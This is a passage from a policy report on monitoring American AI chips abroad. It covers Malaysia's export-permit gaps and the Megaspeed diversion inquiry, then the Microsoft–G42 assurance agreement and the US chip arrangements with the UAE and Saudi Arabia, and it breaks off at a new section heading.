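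The permit also does not apply to remote use. If the Johor company keeps its 500 chips and rents them to the buyer in Shenzhen, the chips never leave Malaysia, so the company needs no permit and the buyer can still train the same model. Malaysian law had no equivalent of the US remote-access rule of November 2026. As Teoh notes, Malaysian data centers did not have to disclose their end users to the government.

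The American chip company Nvidia requires its cloud partners, which in Malaysia include the conglomerate YTL, to provide some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. Nvidia could therefore have known more about the customers of a data center in Johor than the Malaysian government did.

### The proposed monitoring law

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the country was considering a law to monitor data center operations. Applicants to build data centers would have to disclose who would operate them, where they would be, and how many GPUs they would bring in. Johari wanted to ensure that chips subject to US restrictions were brought to Malaysia for domestic use, not re-export (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026, citing Reuters).

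Disclosure of GPU numbers would provide the starting figure that the stock calculation lacks. If an applicant declared 10,000 chips and inspectors later found 7,000, the government could ask the company to account for the other 3,000. The proposal would therefore be a real improvement on the export permit, even though it is still mostly facility monitoring.

Its value depends on when the duty applies. Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, of which 55 were operating, according to a caption in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Johari put the combined maximum power demand of the 117 projects at about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the 1,400 megawatts of capacity that Teoh gives for the country. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and developers often reserve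 more electricity than they ever use. Even so, a law that covered only new applications would miss a large amount of computing that Malaysia has approved but companies have not yet built.

A developer's application can also miss chips that tenants bring in later. A developer applying for permission in 2027 may honestly expect 10,000 GPUs, then lease a hall in 2029 to a company that arrives with 4,000 of its own. The application would not mention the tenant, and the tenant would not have filed one because it built nothing. To keep the numbers accurate, the law would need to require whoever imports or possesses the chips to report them and any later changes.

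The expected disclosures also do not cover customers. "Operator" could mean the company that runs the building or the one that runs the servers, and neither is necessarily the company training a model. Johari described the law as covering the use of high-performance chips, so the government might add customer reporting when it drafts the text. A Malaysian rule could require operators to identify every customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, regardless of the customer's nationality. That would give Malaysia information that the US rule does not require.

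### The Megaspeed affair

The proposed law followed months of accusations against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centers and brings its own servers and chips. Malaysia is the host state for those servers, and Singapore is Megaspeed's home state. The United States is neither, although the chips are American-designed and subject to its export controls.

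The case involves two allegations. One is that Megaspeed helped move Nvidia chips to China, which would have broken US export law if done without a licence. The other is that Chinese companies used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. According to a caption in Tan, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a YTL data center in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The second arrangement was not obviously illegal before the US remote-access rule.

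#### The American and Singaporean investigations

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June.

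Singapore's police and customs service had opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in their purchase of servers. The companies had sent the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the servers never entered the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone on to another destination, contrary to the companies' declarations. This account comes from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

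The two investigations overlapped on June 24, 2025, when American export officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with its chief executive, Alice Huang, present. According to the American account, US agents conducted the check "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials" and interviewed Huang, while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a voluntary check by the Americans and says it was how Singapore first learned of their interest in the company. Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day for their own investigation and impounded her passport.

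Neither government has published what the check found. The servers under investigation had gone to Malaysia, so a visit to Megaspeed's premises in Singapore could have produced documents and answers, but not a count of the machines in Johor. The impounded passport illustrates territorial power, since American agents could ask Huang questions in Singapore but only Singapore could stop her from leaving.

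Singapore then had trouble getting evidence from the United States. Its police wanted information from Supermicro, an American company that supplied servers, but found the company's cooperation limited. They asked US authorities for help at a meeting on July 7, 2025, and starting in September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, but by November 2026 they had received little.

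The public learned of the American investigation in October 2025. *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025) summarises a New York Times report, based on more than six anonymous sources, that the Commerce Department was examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies avoid the controls. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Cotton went further, alleging that the case was another diversion of American chips to China through shell companies and that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese government-owned cloud company (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). He based these allegations on published reporting, and the investigation was still open when he made them.

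In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back to Singapore. She left the same day. The police continued to investigate the company and six other people, none of whom were in Singapore.

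#### Malaysia's response

Megaspeed became a political crisis in Malaysia in November 2026. Some US authorities suspected Alice Huang of having ties to Chinese espionage, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore said it had not investigated her for espionage.

Johari first said on November 10 that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from a foreign authority. Two days later, at the event where he announced the proposed law, he gave a legal reason, telling reporters that if the company had bought GPUs for its own use in the data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

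He was right that Speedmatrix did not need a permit to import the chips and did not have to tell the government who was using them. The Strategic Trade Act would apply only if the chips had left Malaysia. But he assumed they were still there, which was in dispute, and he did not need to prove an offence before sending someone to count them.

Megaspeed replied to the allegations on the same day. Its chairman and chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said the company welcomed appropriate government scrutiny and was committed to showing that it operated responsibly and within US law. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the company has denied being used to get around the export controls.

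MITI took a firmer line on November 13, announcing that it was working with the customs department to find out whether any of the chips the companies had imported had been re-exported and, if so, whether lawfully. It also disclosed that its officials had already visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant. *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (Tan, 2026) quotes the ministry's warning that these visits were part of its regular monitoring of the industry and did not mean that it had cleared any company.

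Malaysian officials had used the host state's greatest advantage, the ability to enter the data centers, without settling the question. The ministry did not describe what they checked. A routine visit might confirm that a tenant has servers and that they are switched on. To detect diversion, the officials would have needed to know how many chips to expect, ideally with serial numbers from Nvidia or Supermicro, and Malaysia's import rules did not provide that number.

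The timing of the permit rule may also limit what the customs inquiry can prove. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the permit requirement took effect in mid-July. If Megaspeed sent chips out of Malaysia before then, it did not need the permit, though it might still have broken other laws, for example by making a false declaration.

The governments' accounts of their contacts are hard to reconcile. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on November 13 that Malaysia had received no formal request about the matter from Singapore or the United States, and that it would cooperate. Singapore's ministry had written the day before that its police had sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions". The servers' declared destination was Malaysia. Perhaps the police had used an informal channel or had asked other countries. In either case, Malaysia's trade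 minister was waiting for a formal request in November 2026, 21 months after Singapore had begun asking where the servers went.

On November 18, Johari still wanted others to supply the evidence. He told Malaysian media that the government had received no proof that tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules, and that he wanted the names of any that had, along with the shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he added. A government can reasonably want documents before it prosecutes anyone, but a smuggler would have avoided creating an honest manifest.

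#### The blacklist and the operators' reactions

Washington acted before Malaysia had announced any findings. On November 23, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to provide listed companies with goods covered by US export controls, and the department will refuse applications by default. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, the rule does not state that a diversion occurred.

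Malaysia said the next day that its investment agency, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, would notify every data center operator in the country and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Only 11 days earlier, MITI had repeated that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though the ministry had also said that it expected companies to take foreign restrictions into account. The advice was not formally enforcement, but it would have had much the same effect on a tenant that lost its lease.

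The ministry also corrected the American list. The United States had placed three of the companies in Malaysia, including PT Megaspeed International. Malaysian officials checked their records and found that it was not a Malaysian entity and neither ran nor rented a data center there. Tan explains that it was an Indonesian subsidiary. The mistake was minor, but a host state can catch such mistakes quickly by checking its own company register.

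Operators' need to borrow money gave them a stronger reason to comply than the government's advice did. DayOne Data Centers, a Singapore-based operator that hopes to list its shares in the United States, began contacting its lenders on November 24. It told them it was moving to end its contract with Speedmatrix, which had leased 18 megawatts from it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

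An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts could run some 14,000 H100s if all the power went to such servers. Allowing for networking and other equipment, the space could probably hold more than 10,000, which is over 13 times the threshold in the US remote-access rule. The reports do not give the number of chips Speedmatrix installed there.

YTL's power company, which owns the group's data center business, lost an eighth of its market value, or about 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week of November 10, before the blacklisting, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. Bankers told Teoh that they had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia and expected delays of up to six months. One investment banker said this was because no lender would deal with a company once the United States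 had opened an investigation into it.

Wong reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) that Singapore was still investigating possible breaches of its own law while working with the US on enforcement.

### What the affair reveals about host and home checks

The evidence was spread across governments and companies. American companies had the sales records, which could show how many servers Megaspeed's suppliers had sold and to whom. Singapore had Megaspeed's officers and declarations. Malaysia had the buildings and the customs records for anything entering or leaving them. Speedmatrix presumably had the best information about who used the chips. An investigator with all four sources could have compared the servers sold with the servers in the racks, and those in the racks with the customer contracts. No government has publicly reported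 doing this.

The affair therefore supports the argument that monitoring by the host state is necessary, but offers little support for relying on it alone. American officials investigated for two years, but their blacklisting rule cited a risk and gave no evidence that specific chips had left Malaysia. They may have withheld such evidence to protect a criminal case, and the legal standard for the list does not require proof of a past violation. If Malaysia had inventoried the servers when they arrived and every few months afterward, it would have been much easier to establish whether any were missing.

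Malaysia failed to settle the matter partly because of choices it could reverse. It had no import permit, no customer reporting and no law requiring data centers to account for their chips. A host with all three might have done far better, so the case is weak evidence against host-state monitoring in general. It is stronger evidence about incentives, because Malaysia proposed its monitoring law only after the scandal threatened its investments, despite more than a year of warnings from Singapore's investigation and the October 2025 news reports.

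The case is a poor guide to how monitoring would work for an American hyperscaler. Megaspeed's headquarters were in Singapore, so American officials had to get its sales records from Nvidia and could visit the company only with its consent. They would have had direct authority over Microsoft. Microsoft also has far more to lose than a specialised cloud company, though Washington can put the smaller company out of business with a listing. But Malaysia might find Microsoft harder to deal with than Speedmatrix, because more of the relevant records and staff would be in the United States.

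The allegations also concerned where the chips went and the nationality of the customers who used them. Nobody was trying to find out whether a particular training run was dangerous or exceeded a limit in an international agreement, and even a complete inventory of Speedmatrix's servers would not have shown either.

### The advantage for American operators

The US rule of November 2026 may change who operates Malaysia's data centers, and therefore how much monitoring Malaysia needs to do itself. The rule exempts American companies, so Amazon can receive chips in Malaysia without the new country licence, while YTL's supplier has to apply for one and wait. The rule does not ban sales to YTL, but a bank choosing between two data center projects will prefer the one whose chips are certain to arrive.

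In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) argues that the threshold for serving Chinese customers is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, so the operators that depend on them would lose customers as well as easy access to chips. A source in Shanghai who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's contracted future capacity might never be built. The damage may be uneven, because Malaysia also hosts computing for social media and online shopping, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

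Johari expected the extra scrutiny to fall on operators with customers from outside the United States, possibly through more due diligence and know-your-customer checks by American authorities. He also promised that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify how the licences would work and would then inform all 117 approved projects. The Malaysian government would thus be relaying American rules to data centers on its own territory. It could collect the customer information for itself at the same time, but Johari did not propose this.

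American companies may not be free to take advantage of the opening. In November, President Trump announced a move to restrict them from building data centers overseas, but the details were still to be settled. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimated that US hyperscalers could relocate only about 36 percent of their overseas capacity to the United States, because of power shortages there, foreign regulations and the need to be near their users. Xinhua reports that Kenanga used this estimate to calculate that about 10 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity was at risk. The two percentages imply that American hyperscalers account for a little over a quarter of the capacity Kenanga counted.

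Malaysia has so far accepted special terms for American companies but refused to extend them to others. On December 1, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not let Washington impose similar limits on Chinese or other foreign investors (Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). The condition applies to chips that leave Malaysian factories and does not directly affect those that data centers import, but his reasoning could easily apply to both. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore at around 38 billion each.

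## The case for shared monitoring: the Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement

In the Megaspeed affair, investigators had to look for records in several countries after suppliers had shipped the chips. An assurance agreement is meant to settle beforehand who keeps each record, who checks it and who can act on it. Microsoft and G42 announced the best-known example in April 2024, together with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42.

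The main argument for this approach is that it rests on consent. Neither government can enforce its rules on the other's territory without permission, but an Emirati company can agree to follow American security rules, and Microsoft can agree to answer questions in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company's consent also makes it harder to accuse Washington of legislating for another country's territory. Talal Al Kaissi, who handled partnerships for G42's AI work, called working with US companies "a strategic commercial decision" and accepted that G42 would have to meet American requirements, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a reprinted Reuters report.

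Emirati officials made similar points to four American researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024 and wrote CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. One official said the UAE understood that the United States could not "shoot itself in the foot" over AI. Another said that the UAE had to separate itself from China in the part of its economy that used sensitive American technology. (The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of the delegation, but did not fund the research.)

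A contract can also give a company powers that its government lacks. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, without going through the Emirati courts. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seize its assets in many countries. The US Commerce Department has no comparable way to collect money from an Emirati company.

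G42's consent was not entirely free, since it needed American chips and had few other ways to get them. But G42 got something in return, unlike a Malaysian cloud company affected by the November 2026 rule.

### G42's Chinese ties and Microsoft's investment

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The company had Huawei equipment in its data centers and stakes in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, which created TikTok. In January 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that G42 had extensive ties to Chinese companies involved in state surveillance and military research (*Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership*, 2024).

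These ties made it harder for Microsoft to get its US chip licences. American export rules put the UAE in the same group as Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. One Emirati official complained to CSIS that this was unfair.

G42 had begun to cut ties with China before the Microsoft deal. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both the United States and China. A G42 representative told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese companies the month before. G42 also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one representative admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove the Huawei equipment.

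The sale of the Chinese stakes is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. As CSIS notes, this looks more like a reorganisation than a real divestment. The transfer shows that cutting G42's ties to China does not cut the Emirati state's, though it would not by itself give a Chinese company access to a chip.

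The US government encouraged the investment. Alexis Serfaty, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that its purpose was to "box out" Chinese investment in Middle Eastern AI. Microsoft executives argued to CSIS that Chinese companies would have built the UAE's AI infrastructure if Microsoft had not.

The companies planned the deal in two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict G42's access to sensitive technology. The second could include exports of advanced chips and model weights. In July 2024, two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the second phase began. Their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), also demanded much stronger safeguards. According to Chavez's *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025), Microsoft responded to pressure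 from Congress by leasing some sensitive AI products to G42 instead of transferring them.

### A private contract with an intergovernmental name

Despite its title, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft calls it a "binding framework between two private companies", and the Abu Dhabi Media Office says only that the companies developed it in consultation with the two governments. Microsoft says it also consulted Republican and Democratic members of Congress and changed the agreement in response to their suggestions.

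Microsoft executives told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft and G42 each give security assurances to their own government. The United States and the UAE had no direct accord on transfers of sensitive technology at the time, though they have since made broader arrangements. The US government therefore had a promise from Microsoft, an American company it could fine. The UAE learned little about what Microsoft would do, because its assurances came from G42, which its own national security adviser chaired.

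The governments' role is vague. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the provisions for the US Commerce Department's approval as "informal". By September, the two companies were working with "support and oversight" from both governments, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). The announcement did not explain what the oversight involved or whether either government could demand the companies' records under the agreement.

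The agreement's text had still not been released when Chavez, who once led Microsoft's US public policy work, reviewed the deal in October 2025. The companies have said publicly that it covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and know-your-customer checks. They have also said that a joint compliance committee meets every quarter and that their teams review progress weekly. The penalties, the London arbitration and the ban on Chinese companies using the technology to train AI models are known from Microsoft executives' interviews with Reuters.

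Other details come from reporting and private interviews. CSIS cites a Semafor report that contractors for the US Defense Department audit the data centers Microsoft operates with G42. The deal also reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

The agreement is only one source of the companies' duties. The export licence that the US government approved in September 2024 requires Microsoft to keep out people from arms-embargoed countries and people on the Entity List, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The restrictions cover people in China and anyone who works for an organisation headquartered there. Two of the sources said the licence also prohibits training models for people from the embargoed countries. Microsoft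 could therefore lose its licence for conduct that G42 might otherwise have treated as a contractual dispute.

G42 accepted further restrictions voluntarily. It refuses to do business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, a combined list of parties subject to American trade restrictions. Chavez treats this policy, along with the removal of Huawei equipment and the sale of the Chinese investments, as corporate decisions that went beyond the agreement. G42 could presumably reverse them without breaking its contract with Microsoft, although it might lose access to future chips.

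### Who performs and checks each commitment

The table combines the agreement's known commitments with the licence conditions that support them. "Commerce" means the US Commerce Department. The division of security work between Microsoft and G42 is inferred from which company runs the cloud and which runs the buildings.

| Commitment | Who performs it | Who checks it | Who learns of a breach | Remedy |
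|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and physical security | Microsoft for Azure, G42 for the buildings | Joint committee; reportedly US defence contractors | Commerce, if it breaks a licence condition; UAE government unknown | Penalties on G42; action against the licence |
| Export controls and technology transfer | Microsoft as licence holder; G42 for its own staff and sites | Joint committee; inspections under US licence rules | Commerce; UAE government unknown | Penalties on G42; US enforcement against Microsoft |
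| Data protection | Both companies; exact division unknown | Joint committee; outside checks unknown | Unknown | Penalties on G42; remedy for customers unknown |
| Customer checks | G42, for users of Microsoft's technology; Microsoft's share unknown | Joint committee; outside checks unknown | Commerce, if it breaks a licence condition; UAE government unknown | Penalties on G42; either company can refuse the customer |
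| Responsible AI | Both companies, under Microsoft's policies | Joint committee; outside checks unknown | Unknown | Penalties on G42; other remedies unknown |

The committee presumably learns of breaches in all five areas, but it is the companies' own body. According to G42 documents that CSIS saw, the US licence requirements include inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and reporting violations to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. CSIS did not describe an equivalent duty to notify an Emirati regulator.

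The known remedies also favour the US side. Microsoft can penalise G42, but neither company has said what G42 could do if Microsoft broke the agreement. The US government can punish Microsoft for export violations. If Microsoft mishandled an Emirati customer's data, the UAE would probably have to rely on its own laws, as it would without the agreement.

The commitment to responsible AI is the least certain. G42 agreed to adopt Microsoft's policies, which include cybersecurity plans for training models and "red teaming", in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. An auditor could confirm that the companies had run these tests but would find it harder to judge whether the tests were good enough, and the companies have not published a standard for judging them.

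### A new tenant in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a trading company that was registered in Dubai last month wants to rent 2,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Abu Dhabi for three months to train a language model. It applies to Core42, the G42 subsidiary that sells services built on Azure.

Core42 would probably screen the company first, because the agreement requires G42 to know who is using Microsoft's technology. It would look for the company and its owners on the Consolidated Screening List. G42 told CSIS that it checks customers who train frontier models especially closely, so a large training run should lead to more questions.

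Core42 could refuse the customer, and so could Microsoft, because it operates the machines and is responsible for meeting the licence conditions. If the customer's owner turned out to be a Chinese AI developer, the agreement and the licence terms that Axios described would both rule out the training. Since November 2026, a supplier who knew about the customer would also have needed a licence to provide the chips, because the request is about ten times the threshold in the US remote-access rule. However, neither company has said that Commerce must approve a rental to an ordinary customer.

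No published term requires anyone to tell the UAE government about the application or the refusal. The government might well find out through Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42 and also holds a government post, but that is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. Dubai's company registry, for instance, might never learn that someone had used it to register a front company. If the tenant had applied directly to Microsoft, G42 might know only that a hall it had leased out was using more electricity.

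If both companies missed the Chinese owner and discovered the mistake six weeks later, Microsoft could stop the job from the control plane. G42's licence procedures would call for a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security. But six weeks of training might already have produced a useful model, and the customer could have copied the weights elsewhere.

If the owner were instead a French investor with no links to China, the customer could pass the known checks even if its model were dangerous. Microsoft's responsible AI policies apply to the models and applications that Microsoft and G42 develop or deploy. It is unclear whether they require a customer to test its model or report the results. The arrangement may therefore have the same blind spot as the US export rules.

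### Licences and expansion since 2024

The agreement has achieved its immediate commercial purpose. Microsoft obtained licences under both President Biden and President Trump, and it credits the first licences largely to its work to meet their security conditions. It says the September 2025 licences came with "updated and stringent" safeguards, which it has not published.

Smith told Semafor that Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE when those licences arrived. The delay suggests that much of the pressure to comply comes from the US government's control over the next shipment. A missing licence can stop Microsoft from serving new customers within months, whereas a penalty in London might take years to collect.

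The 200-megawatt expansion announced in November 2025 will need many more chips. Microsoft and G42 executives told CSIS that a 100-megawatt data center could hold 50,000 to 60,000 H100s, so 200 megawatts could power more than 100,000. By late 2025, Microsoft had licences for 81,900 A100 equivalents, or about 26,000 H100s by the US measure of chip performance. Ordinary cloud servers will fill some of the new space, but Microsoft will still have a strong reason to keep the US government satisfied. In September 2026, a senior executive said the company was sustaining all its planned Gulf investments, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026).

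No breach of the agreement has come to light, which is encouraging, but the companies have announced only how often their committee meets, not what it has found. CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, and its security seemed consistent with normal commercial practice. They could not fully verify G42's broader claims, and they doubted that commercial security was enough against a determined foreign government, which would also be a problem in the United States.

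Compliance has been expensive for G42. One of its executives told CSIS that the cost was driving customers to competitors with looser controls, and wanted the United States to apply the same requirements worldwide. An agreement with a single company may therefore only move risky computing to its competitors.

The agreement also covers a shrinking part of G42's business. Chavez concludes that it appears to apply only to the Azure systems that Microsoft operates in G42's data centers, and not to G42's projects with other companies or to some that use Microsoft technology. In November 2025, the US government approved sales to G42 itself of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). If Microsoft's A100 figures follow the US measure of chip power, that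 approval covers about seven times as much computing power as Microsoft's September licences.

G42 uses a different system for these chips, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. The company's announcement, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, says the system was approved under Commerce Department guidelines. It includes staff screening, access restrictions, and continuous monitoring and logging. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, the equipment in G42's data centers can detect changes in computing activity that might mean a customer is training a very large model. That would be a form of workload monitoring by a company from the host state.

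In 2026, G42 announced that it intended to go further by continuously verifying where its American chips were and using cryptography to track what they were doing. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. The plan includes channels for dealing with "relevant regulatory authorities", but the announcement does not specify which government would see which information. Later that year, the US government eased its rules for the UAE and made G42 and Core42 authorised recipients of advanced chips. If they need fewer individual licences as a result, Washington could have fewer chances to tighten the conditions.

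### Microsoft as its partner's monitor

Microsoft has several reasons to overlook G42's mistakes. It owns part of G42, rents data centers from a G42 subsidiary and plans to expand into Africa and Central Asia with G42's help. A large penalty would reduce the value of Microsoft's investment. In November 2025 Smith, who sits on G42's board, told Semafor that G42 should one day get its own export licences and that it would help if people in Washington knew more about the steps it had taken. He may have been right about G42's progress, but he had an interest in judging it favorably.

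The companies reply that the partnership makes supervision easier. Microsoft's stake and board seat give it access that an outside regulator would not have, and its staff could see for themselves that the Huawei equipment was gone. The House China committee recognised that Microsoft had taken the stake partly to address concerns about G42, but still wanted Congress and the executive branch to examine the deal. Microsoft also points to its consultations with both governments and to a compliance system based on industry auditing standards.

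Microsoft's self-interest supports this reply where Chinese access is concerned. The company plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, about ten times its investment in G42, and a smuggling scandal could cut off the chips that make the rest of that spending worthwhile. Microsoft would be reckless to risk that to protect one tenant or spare its partner a fine. But the incentive is much weaker for problems that neither government is looking for, such as an unsafe training run by an approved customer. It might even discourage Microsoft from reporting a minor violation that it thought it could fix quietly.

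The UAE government also has a conflict of interest as an overseer, because it would be investigating surveillance done on its own behalf if G42 used Microsoft's technology to spy for the state. That would leave Microsoft to confront a partner whose chairman is responsible for national security in the country where its data centers stand. The reported ban on surveillance would be hard to enforce without an outside auditor.

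Chavez also notes that the US government had no central body to monitor how American AI technology was used in foreign data centers, so it relied heavily on measures such as revoking a licence after something had gone wrong. The reported Defense Department contractors may fill part of this gap, but they were testing for security breaches that China could exploit. An auditor who also examined customer and workload records, and reported to both governments, would answer much of the criticism. Microsoft and G42 could provide for one in their contract without waiting for a treaty, though the two governments would have to agree on what each was allowed to see.

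## How the US agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia divide the duties

Microsoft and G42 can write an audit into their contract, but only governments can admit foreign inspectors or change export law. The United States made a broad AI arrangement with the UAE in May 2025 and another with Saudi Arabia that November. In both, the Gulf state gets advanced American chips and promises to protect them. The enforceable duties come mostly from US export licences and regulations, not from the arrangements.

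### The accord with the UAE

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned ten-square-mile, five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus was the first project under a new framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, American companies would operate the data centers, and only US hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers" would get the computing power. The two governments would also work together to improve know-your-customer checks. The announcement did not specify who would approve a provider or which government would see the results of a check.

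The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "a set of joint commitments", but the public knows these only from press releases and officials' remarks. The UAE's ambassador in Washington gave the fullest description two weeks later, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He promised that Emirati organisations with regulated American technology would face regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments", but he did not name an Emirati agency to carry out that oversight. No published term of the Microsoft–G42 agreement gives the host state an oversight role.

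American companies were to run most of the chips. Chavez reports a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 400,000 going to American companies and 100,000 to G42. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, and the governments had not settled its detailed security conditions.

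A joint US-UAE working group first met on March 26, 2026, with officials from five US departments and the White House science office. UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* reproduces the State Department's account, in which the American side called its commitment to supply chips "ironclad" but tied it to "demonstrable security compliance", while the Emirati side wanted to preserve its "sovereign decision-making". They agreed to hold more technical talks on export controls. The group therefore seems to negotiate monitoring rather than carry it out.

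Nothing published shows that the accord legally binds either government. Its known terms include no inspection body, penalties or procedure for settling disputes. The two countries' 2009 agreement on civilian nuclear energy, another sensitive technology, was firmer and resembled a treaty.

### The November 2025 licences

The chip licences have more legal force because the US government can punish a company that breaks their conditions. The US Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor their compliance.

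The department did not publish the requirements. It said BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, so the details may not have been final when it announced the approvals. Chavez had expected licences for the Gulf to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require logging, auditability and US inspection rights. Those terms would be sensible, but outsiders cannot confirm that the licences contain them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a regulatory precedent. Other countries will find it hard to follow that precedent without seeing the conditions.

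G42's plan to track the use of its American chips goes further than the licences are known to require. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that gives "US partners" a real-time view of the chips. But G42 wrote that it "intends to deploy" the tracking, and a month later the State Department described the company and its partners as still exploring the system.

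Helberg, the US under secretary of state, told a House committee in February 2026 that the project was a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). If it works, American officials might learn more about the computing in G42's data centers than any Emirati regulator knows. But unless BIS has made the system a licence condition, G42 could presumably switch it off without breaking US law.

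### The UAE rule of July 2026

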